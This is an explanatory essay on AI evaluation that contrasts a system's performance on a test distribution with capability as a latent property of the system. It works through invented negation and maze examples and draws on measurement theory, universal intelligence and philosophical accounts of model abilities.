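# Performance and capability in AI evaluation: why a capability should not change when the test examples change

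## What is the difference between performance and capability?

In AI evaluation, *performance* is a system's average result on a particular test. A *capability* is a property of the system itself that, together with the demands of a problem, helps explain and predict whether the system will succeed. Many researchers use *ability* to mean the same thing. A harder test lowers a system's performance but doesn't change its capabilities, because the system itself hasn't changed.

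Most published results are performance figures. A developer runs its model on a benchmark, a standard set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers, and reports the percentage correct. But readers usually want to know how the model will do on their own problems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) gives the example of a score of 85% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Readers can get some idea from this score of how well the model handles similar questions overall, but they can't tell why it missed the questions it did, or how it will do on questions that differ much from those in the benchmark.

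### Tasks, instances and distributions

A *task* is a kind of problem, and an *instance*, or *item*, is one example of it. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) uses the example of mazes, where the task is to find a way through a maze and each particular maze is an instance. Burden describes the instances by parameters, which are the width and height of the maze, the layout of its walls, and the location of the goal. Each full set of parameter values specifies exactly one maze, and varying the values produces the whole space of mazes on which someone might test a system.

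No test covers that space evenly, because some mazes are more common in the world or matter more to the tester. Burden mentions a preference for mazes that have a solution, or for mazes within a certain range of sizes. The *test distribution* is how often each kind of instance occurs in a test. It is separate from the task, because two testers can agree on what maze-solving is and still use very different collections of mazes.

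When a system attempts an instance, the tester records a number, say 1 if it escapes the maze within the time limit and 0 if it does not. Many AI systems behave partly at random, so a system may solve a maze on one attempt and fail it on the next. The tester can repeat the attempt and average the results to get the system's success rate on that one maze.

Getting from there to a single score for the whole test takes another average. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, gives a formula for it, which in simpler symbols reads

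$$\text{performance of } s = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \, r_i(s)$$

where $s$ is the system, the instances are numbered from 1 to $n$, $p_i$ is the probability that instance $i$ comes up, and $r_i(s)$ is the result to expect from the system on it. It is often handier to group the instances into kinds. Then the formula becomes

$$\text{performance} = \sum_{k} (\text{share of kind } k \text{ in the test}) \times (\text{success rate on kind } k)$$

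The success rates depend on the system, but whoever put the test together determines the shares. A score can therefore change a lot while the system stays the same.

### The distinction, and an example with negation

Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write in *Evaluation*, their entry for the handbook of the European research network TAILOR, that "performance is affected by the distribution, while capability is not". They use negation as an example. "The door is not locked" contains a simple negation, while "It is not true that the door is not locked" contains two, which cancel out. If a person or computer can handle simple negation and many double negations are added to the dataset, the score may well go down. The capability of handling simple negation remains, because a capability should be a property of the individual, which has not changed.

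That "should" is a requirement on the concept. Nobody established it by experiment, and it needs arguments of its own.

The capability in the example is handling *simple* negation. If the claim had been about negation in general, the system's failures on double negations would have been evidence against it, and a tester would have had good reason to think less of the system. But only the tester's opinion would have changed, because the system couldn't handle double negation before the new items were added either.

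A comparison of two systems makes the consequences easier to see. All the figures in it are invented. System A gets 96% of simple negations right and 30% of double negations. System B gets 85% of simple negations right and 70% of double negations. The formula then gives these scores:

| Share of simple negations in the test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| 90% | 89.4% | 83.5% |
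| about 78% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| 50% | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| 0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |

In the second row, A scores 0.9 × 96 plus 0.1 × 30, or 89.4, which is about six points more than B. When only half the items are simple negations, B leads by 14.5 points. A's lead over B, in percentage points, is 51 times the share of simple negations minus 40, so the two systems tie when that share is 40/51, or about 78%. Although neither system changes from row to row, A ranks first when the share is higher than that and B ranks first when it is lower.

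The mix of items also affects A's score more than B's. When the share of simple items falls from 90% to 50%, A's score drops by more than 26 points and B's by only 6. Someone who saw A's two scores without knowing that the mix had changed could easily conclude that the developer had released a worse version.

Performance is still useful to measure. A company that will use the system on texts where nine negations in ten are simple should buy A, and 89.4% is the number it needs. But it is a mistake to apply that number to texts with a different mix, or to treat it as a measure of how good the system is at negation, which can't be determined from the table alone.

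Burden points out that a score is hard to interpret even on a single test. A system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50% on the same test, but it may still be poor if the instances were trivially easy, and the one that scores 50% may be rather good if they were very hard. Two systems that both score 99% may differ a great deal in what they can do without the test showing it, because it had too few hard instances to separate them.

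A reversal similar to the invented one occurred in Melting Pot, a real contest for AI agents that have to get along with other agents in simulated worlds. The organisers ran the final entries of 23 teams on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how well each entry could cooperate, using a model that accounts for how much cooperation each scenario required. By these estimates, some lower-scoring entries were better cooperators than higher-scoring ones, and the top entries tended to earn their points in scenarios where cooperation was of little use. The estimates depend on the researchers' labels for the scenarios, which they want to refine, so the individual profiles deserve some caution. Still, a contest meant to find good cooperators could reward entries for something else because of the scenarios it contained.

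### A change of distribution is different from bad luck in the draw

Scores also vary because a test contains a limited number of items, and a system may be lucky or unlucky in which ones it gets. If a tester draws 100 items at random from a pool with 90% simple negations, A's expected score is 89.4%, but its actual score could easily be six points higher or lower. If A and B each took a separate test like this, B would score higher about one time in ten, although A is better on that mix. With 10,000 items, the margin on A's score shrinks to about 0.6 points, and B would almost never score higher.

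This is sampling error, which the tester can reduce by using more items, but more items don't correct for a change of distribution. With ten thousand items from the 90% pool, the tester can measure A's score on that pool very precisely, but A will still get about 63% on the half-and-half test.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes explicit statistical models for benchmark results. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, distinguishes two quantities that a single reported accuracy tends to conflate. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on exactly the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions from which the benchmark's questions are sampled. The margin of error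 is wider for generalized accuracy because it must account for the selection of the questions as well as inconsistency in the answers. Two models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Generalized accuracy is still performance, because it is an average over the wider population's own mix of examples. An error bar around A's 89.4% covers other tests drawn from the same pool, so it would not reach 63%.

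The items in a test don't have to occur in the same proportions as the problems the score describes. Hernández-Orallo separates the definition of a benchmark, which is the set of problems and their probabilities, from the few exercises that a tester administers. Because drawing exercises in strict proportion is often wasteful, he recommends a more varied sample with a correction afterwards. A tester could give A 500 simple and 500 double negations, measure the success rate on each kind, and then weight the two rates 90 to 10. The expected result is again 89.4%. The score reflects the distribution in the weights, so a reader who counts the items in the file can get that distribution wrong.

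### Where the contrast comes from

The TAILOR entry credits the idea of measuring capabilities to an article by one of its authors, *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016), which appeared in the 2017 volume of *Artificial Intelligence Review*. The article contrasts *task-oriented* evaluation, which characterises a system by the tasks it was built to solve, with *ability-oriented* evaluation, which characterises it by its cognitive abilities.

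In the preprint from the 2014 summer-school lecture that led to the article, Hernández-Orallo ties the contrast to two kinds of system. A program for scheduling or playing chess has one job, and its users know what instances to expect, so they need a measure of its performance on those instances. Other systems, such as assistants and household robots, have to handle whatever tasks their users come up with, including ones that no designer foresaw. The formula for performance can't be completed for these systems, because nobody knows the shares of tasks that nobody has thought of yet. Evaluators can instead ask whether such a system has the reasoning, learning or verbal abilities that new tasks are likely to require.

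He defines a cognitive ability as a property of an individual that enables it to do well at many different information-processing tasks. He concedes that this may look like a mere change of perspective, from the problems to the systems, but replies that the definition makes the ability a requirement. An individual that lacks the ability performs worse, though having it doesn't guarantee good performance, because a task can require several things at once. Driving well, for example, requires spatial abilities, but many people with good spatial abilities can't drive.

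One of his examples shows how easily the two kinds of evaluation get mixed up. Researchers hold a regular competition for planning programs. In his terms, planning is the goal of these programs and not a resource they draw on, even though it sounds like an ability. The programs only plan, and cannot recognise, among problems of many kinds, the ones where planning would help. Researchers do that for them and build a planning module into a larger system.

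At the time, he said ability-oriented evaluation was only beginning and warned that some of the proposals might go in the wrong direction. Others have since drawn the same contrast. In an OECD checklist for AI tests, evaluators record whether a test only measures performance on a task, such as protein folding or credit scoring, or can also measure a capability, such as "dealing with negation". *Just aware enough* (2026), on how to evaluate awareness in artificial systems, adopts the rule that specialised systems should be tested on tasks and more general systems on abilities.

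However, people use the word "capability" in different ways. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that nearly all current AI evaluations implicitly define capability as a model's average performance under the question distribution. They trace this to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century account of human testing, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. If the true score is an average over the questions, then a different set of questions gives a different true score. A developer who uses "capability" in this sense is talking about performance, and A's capability in this sense does drop from 89.4% to 63%. Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory of capability is strictly better than the rest, but they want evaluators to state which one they are using.

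### Yes or no, or a level

In the same passage of *Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe capabilities in two ways. The statement "The system can handle simple negation" sounds either true or false, but they also write of estimating the *level* of a capability, which they say is much more challenging than measuring performance. Both ways of describing capabilities are common, and they lead to different models.

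Jo and Wilson describe cognitive diagnostic models, a family of models from educational testing that covers the yes-or-no version. Each test-taker either has or lacks each of several skills, and each question requires some of them. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker with all the required skills may still *slip* and get the question wrong, and one without them may still *guess* right, so scores can be below 100% with mastery and above zero without it.

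In this model, the rates of slipping and guessing depend only on the question, so two systems that have both mastered simple negation should do equally well on the same simple items. But A gets 96% and B gets 85%. Either B has not mastered simple negation and is remarkably good at getting the answer some other way, or "simple negation" is several skills and B lacks one of them. With a model that has levels of ability, we can say more plainly that A has somewhat more of the ability than B.

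Burden suggests that a system could have a "size" capability, given by the largest maze that it can reliably solve. As an invented example, suppose a system solves all mazes with sides of 10 cells, 95% of those with sides of 20, 40% of those with sides of 30 and 5% of those with sides of 40. If "reliably" means at least nine times in ten, the system's capability level is 20. Its expected score is 60% on a test with equal numbers of all four sizes, and 97.5% on a test with equal numbers of only the two smaller sizes. The level is 20 in both cases, although a tester who had seen only the smaller mazes could conclude only that it is at least 20.

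A level of this sort assumes that the instances have some order. Burden asks whether a chess program that can beat the world champion but lose to an amateur is "good at chess". We could easily compute its score against a given set of opponents, but it would be much harder to say what its level was.

### Why a breakdown by kind is still performance

Reporting the success rates separately, 96% for simple negation and 30% for double negation, is better than reporting only the overall score, because anyone can then recompute the score for a new mix of the two. But each rate is still an average over instances, so it measures performance on a narrower distribution rather than capability.

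Suppose half of the simple negations in the test are in short sentences, where A gets 99% right, and half are in long ones, where it gets 93%. The average is the 96% in the example. Another tester who used only long sentences would report 93% for "simple negation" for the same system. Even if testers split the items by length and then by vocabulary, the score within each group could still depend on which examples they chose.

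Tešić and colleagues note that a system scoring 30% in one domain and 80% in another may not be better at the second, because the items there may just be easier. The domain scores also apply only to datasets divided into the same domains, with the same difficulty within each. NIST statisticians, for example, analysed the answers of 22 large language models to GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, and found that the chemistry questions were particularly difficult for the models compared with those in physics and biology. A low chemistry score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a given model is worse at chemistry than at physics.

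Reporting the worst result instead of the average, an alternative Hernández-Orallo lists, doesn't solve the problem either. Worst-case performance doesn't depend on how many items of each kind the test contains, but it still depends on which kinds are included. With the two kinds of item, A's worst case is 30% and B's is 70%, whatever the mix. If someone adds a few triple negations, of which B gets 10% right, B's worst case falls to 10%.

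If we keep splitting the test examples into smaller groups, we eventually reach single instances. A system's success rate on one particular sentence stays the same when the other examples change, as a capability should, but it is nearly useless because we can infer nothing from it about the next sentence. A capability has to apply to instances that nobody has tried yet. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds this into its definition of a capability as a latent property of a system that explains and predicts success across tasks. "Latent" means that researchers cannot observe the property and have to infer it. The property is also monotonic, meaning that more of it never makes success less likely.

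The definition separates properties of the system from properties of the test items. An item's *demand* is how much of a given capability it requires. For example, the side length of a maze is a demand on the "size" capability, and the number of negations in a sentence might be a demand on the ability to handle negation. *Difficulty* is broader and means how hard an item is overall. To predict the result on a new maze, a tester compares its size with the system's capability level. The mix of mazes in the original test isn't part of this comparison.

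This is more work than counting correct answers. As Burden notes, most capabilities that people care about show up only in tasks that also require other capabilities, so the tester needs to understand in detail how the capability and the difficulty of an instance combine to produce success or failure. If the tester misjudges what the items demand, the estimate of the system's level will be wrong too, however many items the test contains.

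## Why should a capability stay the same when the examples change?

The argument that a capability should not depend on the test examples can start from what the word "capability" means, what we expect of a measuring instrument, or what evaluators use test results for. Each starting point supports a slightly different conclusion. Serious opponents of this view think an evaluator should report only the average score on a clearly stated set of problems.

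### The argument from meaning

According to *Evaluation*, a capability should stay the same when the examples change because it belongs to the individual. Choosing different test questions doesn't change a system's code or parameters, so it shouldn't change the capability either.

Some properties can change even when the thing that has them does not. A woman stops being the tallest person in the room when someone taller walks in, although her height is the same. Similarly, a model can stop being the best on a leaderboard when a higher-scoring model is added. The argument works only if a capability is like the woman's height rather than her rank in the room.

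The argument also does not cover changes to the system itself. If a developer trains System A on thousands of double negations and its success rate on them rises from 30% to 80%, A has probably become more capable of handling them. Even if the developer keeps the old product name, the parameters have changed, so the capability may have changed too.

The argument from meaning has a bigger weakness, because performance on a *fixed* distribution is also a property of the system. A averages 89.4% on texts where nine negations in ten are simple, and that stays true even when someone tests it on a half-and-half mix and gets 63%. Similarly, a car's fuel consumption on the motorway is a fact about the car even when it's being driven in town. So the argument shows that a score without a stated distribution can't be a capability, but it doesn't show that anything is better than a score with a stated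 distribution.

### The argument from measurement

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure attitudes, such as how pacifist or militarist a person is. His method, described in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (Thurstone, 1928), starts with a long list of statements of opinion. Two or three hundred people sort the statements into eleven piles, from one extreme to the other, and each statement's position on the scale is the median of their placements. Other people then tick the statements they agree with, and each person's score is the average position of the statements they ticked.

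Thurstone insisted that no one accept the method until a test showed that the positions of the statements didn't depend on the opinions of the people who sorted them. We would likewise trust a yardstick less if it measured differently depending on whether the object was a rug or a picture. He proposed building the scale twice, once with several hundred militarists and once with several hundred pacifists, to see if the positions came out practically the same.

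This requirement keeps the scale independent of the people who help to build it. AI evaluators worry more about the choice of items, a problem Thurstone also noticed. Allport had earlier counted how many people endorsed each statement. Thurstone objected that if such counts were read as a distribution of attitudes, a researcher could give the distribution any shape by adding or removing statements. Percentages of correct answers have the same defect, because they also depend on which items are included.

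The statistician Georg Rasch, quoted in *Specific objectivity*, later asked that comparisons between individuals not depend on which tests or items the tester used, and that comparisons between items not depend on which individuals took part. He also devised a statistical model that meets both requirements when the data fit the model.

A person's score can still depend on which items are in the test, even when every item has a position on a scale. Suppose someone agrees with every statement from position 3 to position 7, and the list has one statement at each whole number. The average position of the statements they accept is 5. If the tester adds three more statements at position 3, the average drops to 4.25, although the person's attitude hasn't changed. Thurstone avoided this by choosing statements at even intervals. A tester could also report the range of statements the person accepts,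 which is 3 to 7 with either list. Burden's "size" capability, the largest maze a system can reliably solve, is closer to this second solution.

Thurstone limited his claim in two ways that matter for AI. First, a measuring instrument only has to work for the objects it is intended for. He expected a scale on the prohibition of alcohol to give strange results in a country where prohibition wasn't an issue. Second, he didn't expect a person's attitude to stay constant. It might change from one day to the next, and he wanted to measure such changes, so he also wanted to know how much error came from the scale.

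Real data can fail the requirement set by the argument from measurement, and Systems A and B do fail it. A is better at simple negation (96% against 85%) and B is better at double negation (70% against 30%), so any comparison of their ability at "negation" as a whole depends on the test items. A defender of capabilities can reasonably answer here that these are two abilities and that each system is ahead in one. But someone who gave that answer every time two systems swapped places would end up with nearly as many abilities as items. We have to find out from results whether a manageable number of abilities is enough.

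### The argument from use

Burden argues that the purpose of evaluation is prediction. Universities look at standardised test scores because they expect the scores to indicate how applicants will do in their studies. Similarly, buyers of AI systems will give them examples that weren't in the test, so a test result helps buyers only if it reflects something that carries over to those examples.

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who promote an evaluation method of that name, argues against aggregate scores because they assume that test conditions match deployment conditions, which is no longer true of general-purpose models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, attributes the limited predictive power of benchmarks to how poorly results transfer across diverse tasks.

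I think many evaluators would find this the most persuasive of the three arguments, because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines a word. But it only gives us a reason to look for something that carries over to new examples, and doesn't guarantee that we'll find it. Even if we do, it may not be a capability, because success rates on particular kinds of problem may carry over too.

### Three ways the test can change

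A new test set may contain the same kinds of examples in different proportions, or it may contain new kinds. Sometimes the examples stay the same and the conditions change, such as the prompt, the tools or the time limit. The case for a stable capability is strongest when only the proportions change.

Suppose a company wants to use System A on texts where 70% of the negations are simple and 30% are double. Nobody has tested A on that mix, but its success rates on the two kinds are known, so the expected score is

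$$0.7 \times 96\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 76.2\%$$

The same calculation for B gives 80.5%, so the company should prefer B. In this method, called *reweighting*, the tester keeps the success rate for each kind and replaces the old shares with the new ones.

The prediction is only as accurate as the success rates it uses. If they came from a test of 100 items with the 90/10 mix, A's 30% on double negation would be based on only ten sentences. The margin of error on the 76.2% would be roughly nine points either way, mostly because of those ten sentences. Reweighting is least precise when examples that were rare in the old mix are common in the new one.

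The prediction can also fail because one label covers items of differing difficulty, and adding more items won't fix that. Suppose four in five of the old double negations were in short sentences, where A got 34% right, and the rest were in long sentences, where it got 14%. Together these give 30%. If all the new double negations are in long sentences, A's expected score is 0.7 × 96 plus 0.3 × 14, or 71.4%, almost five points below the prediction.

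A tester who had recorded sentence length could have divided the double negations into two kinds and correctly predicted 71.4%. If the old test had contained no long double negations, the tester would have had no success rate for them. Without some assumption that connects the new sentences to the old ones, A could score anywhere from 0% to 100% on the new sentences and anywhere from 67.2% to 97.2% in total.

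If longer sentences make greater demands on a system, and its success falls steadily as they get longer, a tester can use a capability estimate to extend the trend to lengths that weren't in the test. The system's capability is the same whether or not the trend continues, but the tester's estimate of it may be wrong, and the new results may be a reason to revise it.

The ADeLe Team's method predicted language models' results fairly well on unfamiliar tasks, though somewhat less well than on new items from familiar tasks. The method rates how much each item demands of 18 capabilities and uses these ratings to predict which items a model will get right. The team tested it on 15 language models, none newer than early 2025, and measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The scores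 for the 15 models ranged from 0.775 to 0.882 on new items from familiar tasks, and from 0.732 to 0.851 on unfamiliar tasks. Every model's score was lower on unfamiliar tasks, by about 0.03 on average.

A change in background conditions is harder to classify. Thurstone thought a church school would learn little by giving its students a questionnaire about the church, even if the questions were good and the students' attitudes stable, because students would have reason to hide unorthodox views. Jo and Wilson point out that an AI system's sampling settings and the surrounding conversation shift its results systematically, so these shifts can't be treated as random noise. If a tester adds a calculator or a longer prompt, it is debatable whether the test is still measuring the same system.

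Even changing the mix of test items can change the test conditions. If the system sees all the items in one conversation, a run of double negations may affect how it reads the next sentence. Reweighting is safe only if the system's result on each item doesn't depend on the others, which testers can usually ensure by starting a new conversation for each item.

### The case for reporting only performance

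Statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, judges a predictor by its *expected risk*:

$$R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the predictor, $D$ is the distribution that supplies examples $x$ with correct answers $y$, and $\ell$ is the loss, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With that loss, the expected risk is one minus the accuracy. A predictor's risk is defined only for a given distribution.

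Someone can argue on this basis that performance on a stated distribution $D$ is the only well-defined thing to report. If two testers agree on $D$, their results differ only by sampling error. If they want to measure "negation ability" instead, they have to agree on what each sentence requires and how those requirements combine, and they may never agree.

Rankings seem to support this view. One system scores at least as high as another on *every* mix only if it does at least as well on every kind of item. Otherwise, a tester can reverse the order by putting all the weight on a kind where the other system is better. Neither A nor B does at least as well as the other on every kind, and the same is true of many real pairs of systems. For these pairs, the question of which is better has no answer until someone specifies what the system is for.

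I see no inconsistency in this position, but it is more restrictive than it looks. People who accept it can't take a good benchmark score as a reason to expect good work on texts of unknown kinds or in an unknown mix, unless they also assume something about what those texts share with the benchmark. That assumption will provide much of what a theory of capability is meant to provide.

When the deployment distribution is known, average performance is the right quantity to measure. Jo and Wilson use the example of a program that detects a rare disease. It is useful if it finds the disease when present and avoids false alarms in the population where doctors will use it. Plain accuracy is a poor summary, because if one person in a hundred is ill, a program that calls everyone healthy is 99% accurate. Better performance measures solve that problem without a theory of latent abilities. The ADeLe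 Team also accepts aggregate scores for assessing a system on a specific task.

A known population can still change. Suppose the program finds 90% of the sick and correctly clears 95% of the healthy. If 1% of patients have the disease, only about 15% of its alarms are right, but if 10% have it, two thirds are. A hospital that knows both success rates can calculate the new share of correct alarms by reweighting, but it can't do this from the old share alone.

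Another defence of plain scores, described by Jo and Wilson, is that benchmarks are engineering tools. Developers need quick feedback, and accuracy is easy to compute and explain. On this view, a benchmark can be somewhat vague about what it measures if it correlates with later performance or the developers' intuition. Jo and Wilson reply that this use is legitimate but still involves assumptions about which variation matters. They want developers to state those assumptions, and doing so need not slow anyone down.

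Suppose a new version of A gets 98% of simple negations right, up from 96%, but only 20% of double negations, down from 30%. Its score on the 90/10 benchmark rises from 89.4% to 90.2%. A team that looked only at the total score would release the new version as an improvement. It would be an improvement on the benchmark's mix of examples, but a customer with many double negations would get a worse product.

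Jo and Wilson also answer people who care mainly about predicting real outcomes, such as safety incidents or user satisfaction, and see less need for interpretable skills. They agree that downstream performance is the final test, but argue that explicit models of capability can clarify what a score predicts. This disagreement is partly empirical, because if plain scores predicted outcomes in new settings as well as capability estimates did, usefulness for prediction would be no reason to prefer the estimates.

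### Universal intelligence: an ability defined as a weighted sum

If every score needs a distribution, perhaps there is one that suits all agents and purposes. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to specify one. They start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

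The agent is $\pi$, and each $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards. $E$ contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with ten more bits of complexity than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

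Legg and Hutter call this a measure of ability, but it is calculated the same way as performance, by multiplying results by weights and adding them up. It does reward breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well in one environment with a small weight and badly nearly everywhere else, so its universal intelligence is very low. The measure is also stable in one sense, because its definition fixes the environments and their weights, so testers can't change them.

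There are infinitely many environments, so no distribution can give them all the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit, on average, from reasoning this way.

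*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence across many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Simplicity also isn't the same as ease. Legg and Hutter themselves describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) criticises using such a distribution instead of an actual measure of difficulty. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the weights make an agent's score depend almost completely on the simpler ones.

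The deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure it on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. Switching to another machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, because a translator program can convert between the two. But a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple.

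Eight years later, Hutter was much less optimistic. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct an environment where the agent's first action brings either the full reward forever or nothing. They then give this environment 99.9% of the total weight, which the rules permit. An agent's first action now determines whether it scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

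They use constructions of this kind to show that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can come as close as you like to the top score under a suitable choice of weights. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score under one choice, can get almost zero under another. They call the measure "entirely subjective". Comparing agents without weights doesn't help, because they also prove that no agent does at least as well as another in all these environments and better in some.

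It's fair to object that nobody would choose such weights in practice, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their main examples are unnatural. But it's hard to say what a natural machine would be. One attempt to find a preferred machine compared how easily machines simulate one another, but it failed because the distribution it required doesn't exist. Someone could allow only machines with short translators to and from a standard one, but would then have to choose the standard. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, individual testers don't choose the examples, but whoever chooses the machine still influences which agents count as intelligent.

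## What does it mean to say that an AI system has a capability?

Legg and Hutter's formula treats an ability as a sum of results, but an older tradition, which began in linguistics, treats it as something that underlies them. Chomsky (1965) wanted a theory of language to describe an ideal speaker-listener, who knows the language perfectly and never forgets, gets distracted or makes a slip. He called the speaker's knowledge of the language *competence* and the actual use of language in concrete situations *performance*. A mistake in performance doesn't always mean a gap in competence, since someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually still knows the past tense of "swim".

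### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied this distinction to AI. Some of its best examples come from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, the babies stared longer at objects that floated than at objects resting on a surface. So they had expectations about gravity that their everyday behaviour didn't reveal.

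Making such allowances can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence itself.

Firestone wants "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines too. For example, an image classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call the picture anything. Researchers can make people use the same list, put human limits on the machine, or give each a version of the task that suits it. Researchers still disagree about this approach, and some want people and models to take identical tests, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

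Competence should stay the same under distraction and poor conditions, while a capability in the measurement sense should stay the same when the test items change. Suppose a badly worded prompt cuts System A's score on the 90/10 mix of negations from 89.4% to 75%. Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance applies here, because the items are the same and only the conditions are worse. A's drop to 63% on the half-and-half mix is different, because the mix of items has changed and nothing has hindered the system.

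A speaker can have full competence and still reach only a modest level of a capability. English speakers, for example, lose track of sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Firestone explains this by saying that they know the grammar but run out of working memory, so their competence is intact. Someone measuring a capability would treat the depth of nesting as a demand and report the depth at which speakers start to fail. If a translation system has the same problem, its customers will care about that depth, because the system will mistranslate sentences that exceed its memory, even if it knows the grammar.

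### Kevin and the Ming vases

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, try to state exactly what a claim such as "this model can add" means. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To test him, someone has to choose the vases, decide what counts as a right answer, and set the background conditions, such as the lighting and whether Kevin may pick the vases up. In a test of a language model's addition, each pair of numbers takes the place of a vase, and the wording of the prompt is one of the background conditions.

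Harding and Sharadin want an account of capabilities to meet three requirements. The simplest is *reliability*: the more reliably a system succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. By guessing, Kevin has an even chance of being right about one vase, but only about one chance in a thousand of being right about ten. Harding and Sharadin also imagine a program, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every *token* (a word or piece of a word) at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any given answer, but nobody would say on that basis that it can do arithmetic.

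An account should also respect the difference between *competence and performance*. Kevin doesn't lose his ability when he is distracted or the room is dark. Similarly, changing a language model's prompt, how it picks its next token, or even how a program splits text into tokens can raise its score substantially. Harding and Sharadin think the capability stays the same in these cases and the tester brings it out better.

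Their remaining requirement is *non-coincidence*. Kevin might get every vase right because he has memorised which ones are fake. Or he might be picking out the battered vases in a collection where those happen to be the forgeries. In either case he would be very reliable but still unable to detect forgeries.

This requirement leads Harding and Sharadin to reject the "orthodox" analysis, which they believe most machine-learning practitioners hold. On that analysis, a model can do X if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably does X across the examples. This allows for bad prompts, because one good prompt is enough. But a user could tell a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then ask for 23 + 34. The model would answer correctly without adding the numbers. The same would be true if the user asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happened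 to pick 57.

Testing a model on more sums doesn't necessarily show whether it can add. Harding and Sharadin count any rule that turns an example into an input as a prompting strategy, so a tester could work out each sum beforehand and put the answer in the instruction. A model that could only copy would then get every addition right. It would reliably succeed in at least one set of background conditions, which is enough for it to count as able to add on the orthodox analysis.

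### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin's own proposal adapts an old idea about people, that they can do what they would do if they tried. Their *conditional analysis of model abilities* holds, roughly, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More precisely, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across examples, the model succeeds at X if being directed at X is the best explanation of its output.

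"Trying" here is shorthand for that explanation and doesn't require a will or an intention. A tester can check whether a model is trying to add by changing the numbers or only the wording. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 34 should change the output, but rewording it as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not.

The model that was told to output 57 fails the first half of this test, because it still answers 57 when the sum is 24 + 34. The model that picks a random number fails the second half. If it chooses evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it has a ten in eleven chance of giving a different answer when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus". The tester needs to keep any planted answer fixed when changing the sum, because changing the instruction to "output 58" at the same time would change the output just as if the model were adding.

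A model can also try and fail. For example, a model that leaves out the carry and answers 71 to 47 + 34, however the question is worded, is plausibly trying to add.

The two changes alone can't show what a model is trying to do. Suppose a model misreads the plus sign and multiplies. It answers 782 to 23 + 34 and 816 to 24 + 34, and rewording makes no difference. It passes both halves of the test, so it would count as trying to add and failing, when it is actually multiplying. The full definition avoids this mistake because multiplication explains those answers better than addition does. But to apply the definition, the tester has to think of the rival explanations and find examples on which they lead to different answers. For Kevin, one such example might be a forgery in excellent condition.

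Harding and Sharadin admit that their test can't distinguish between two abilities that lead to the same behaviour in all conditions. They also admit that there may be no irrelevant change to make in a translation task, because nearly any change to the input changes the correct output. In such cases, researchers may have to look at the computations inside the model.

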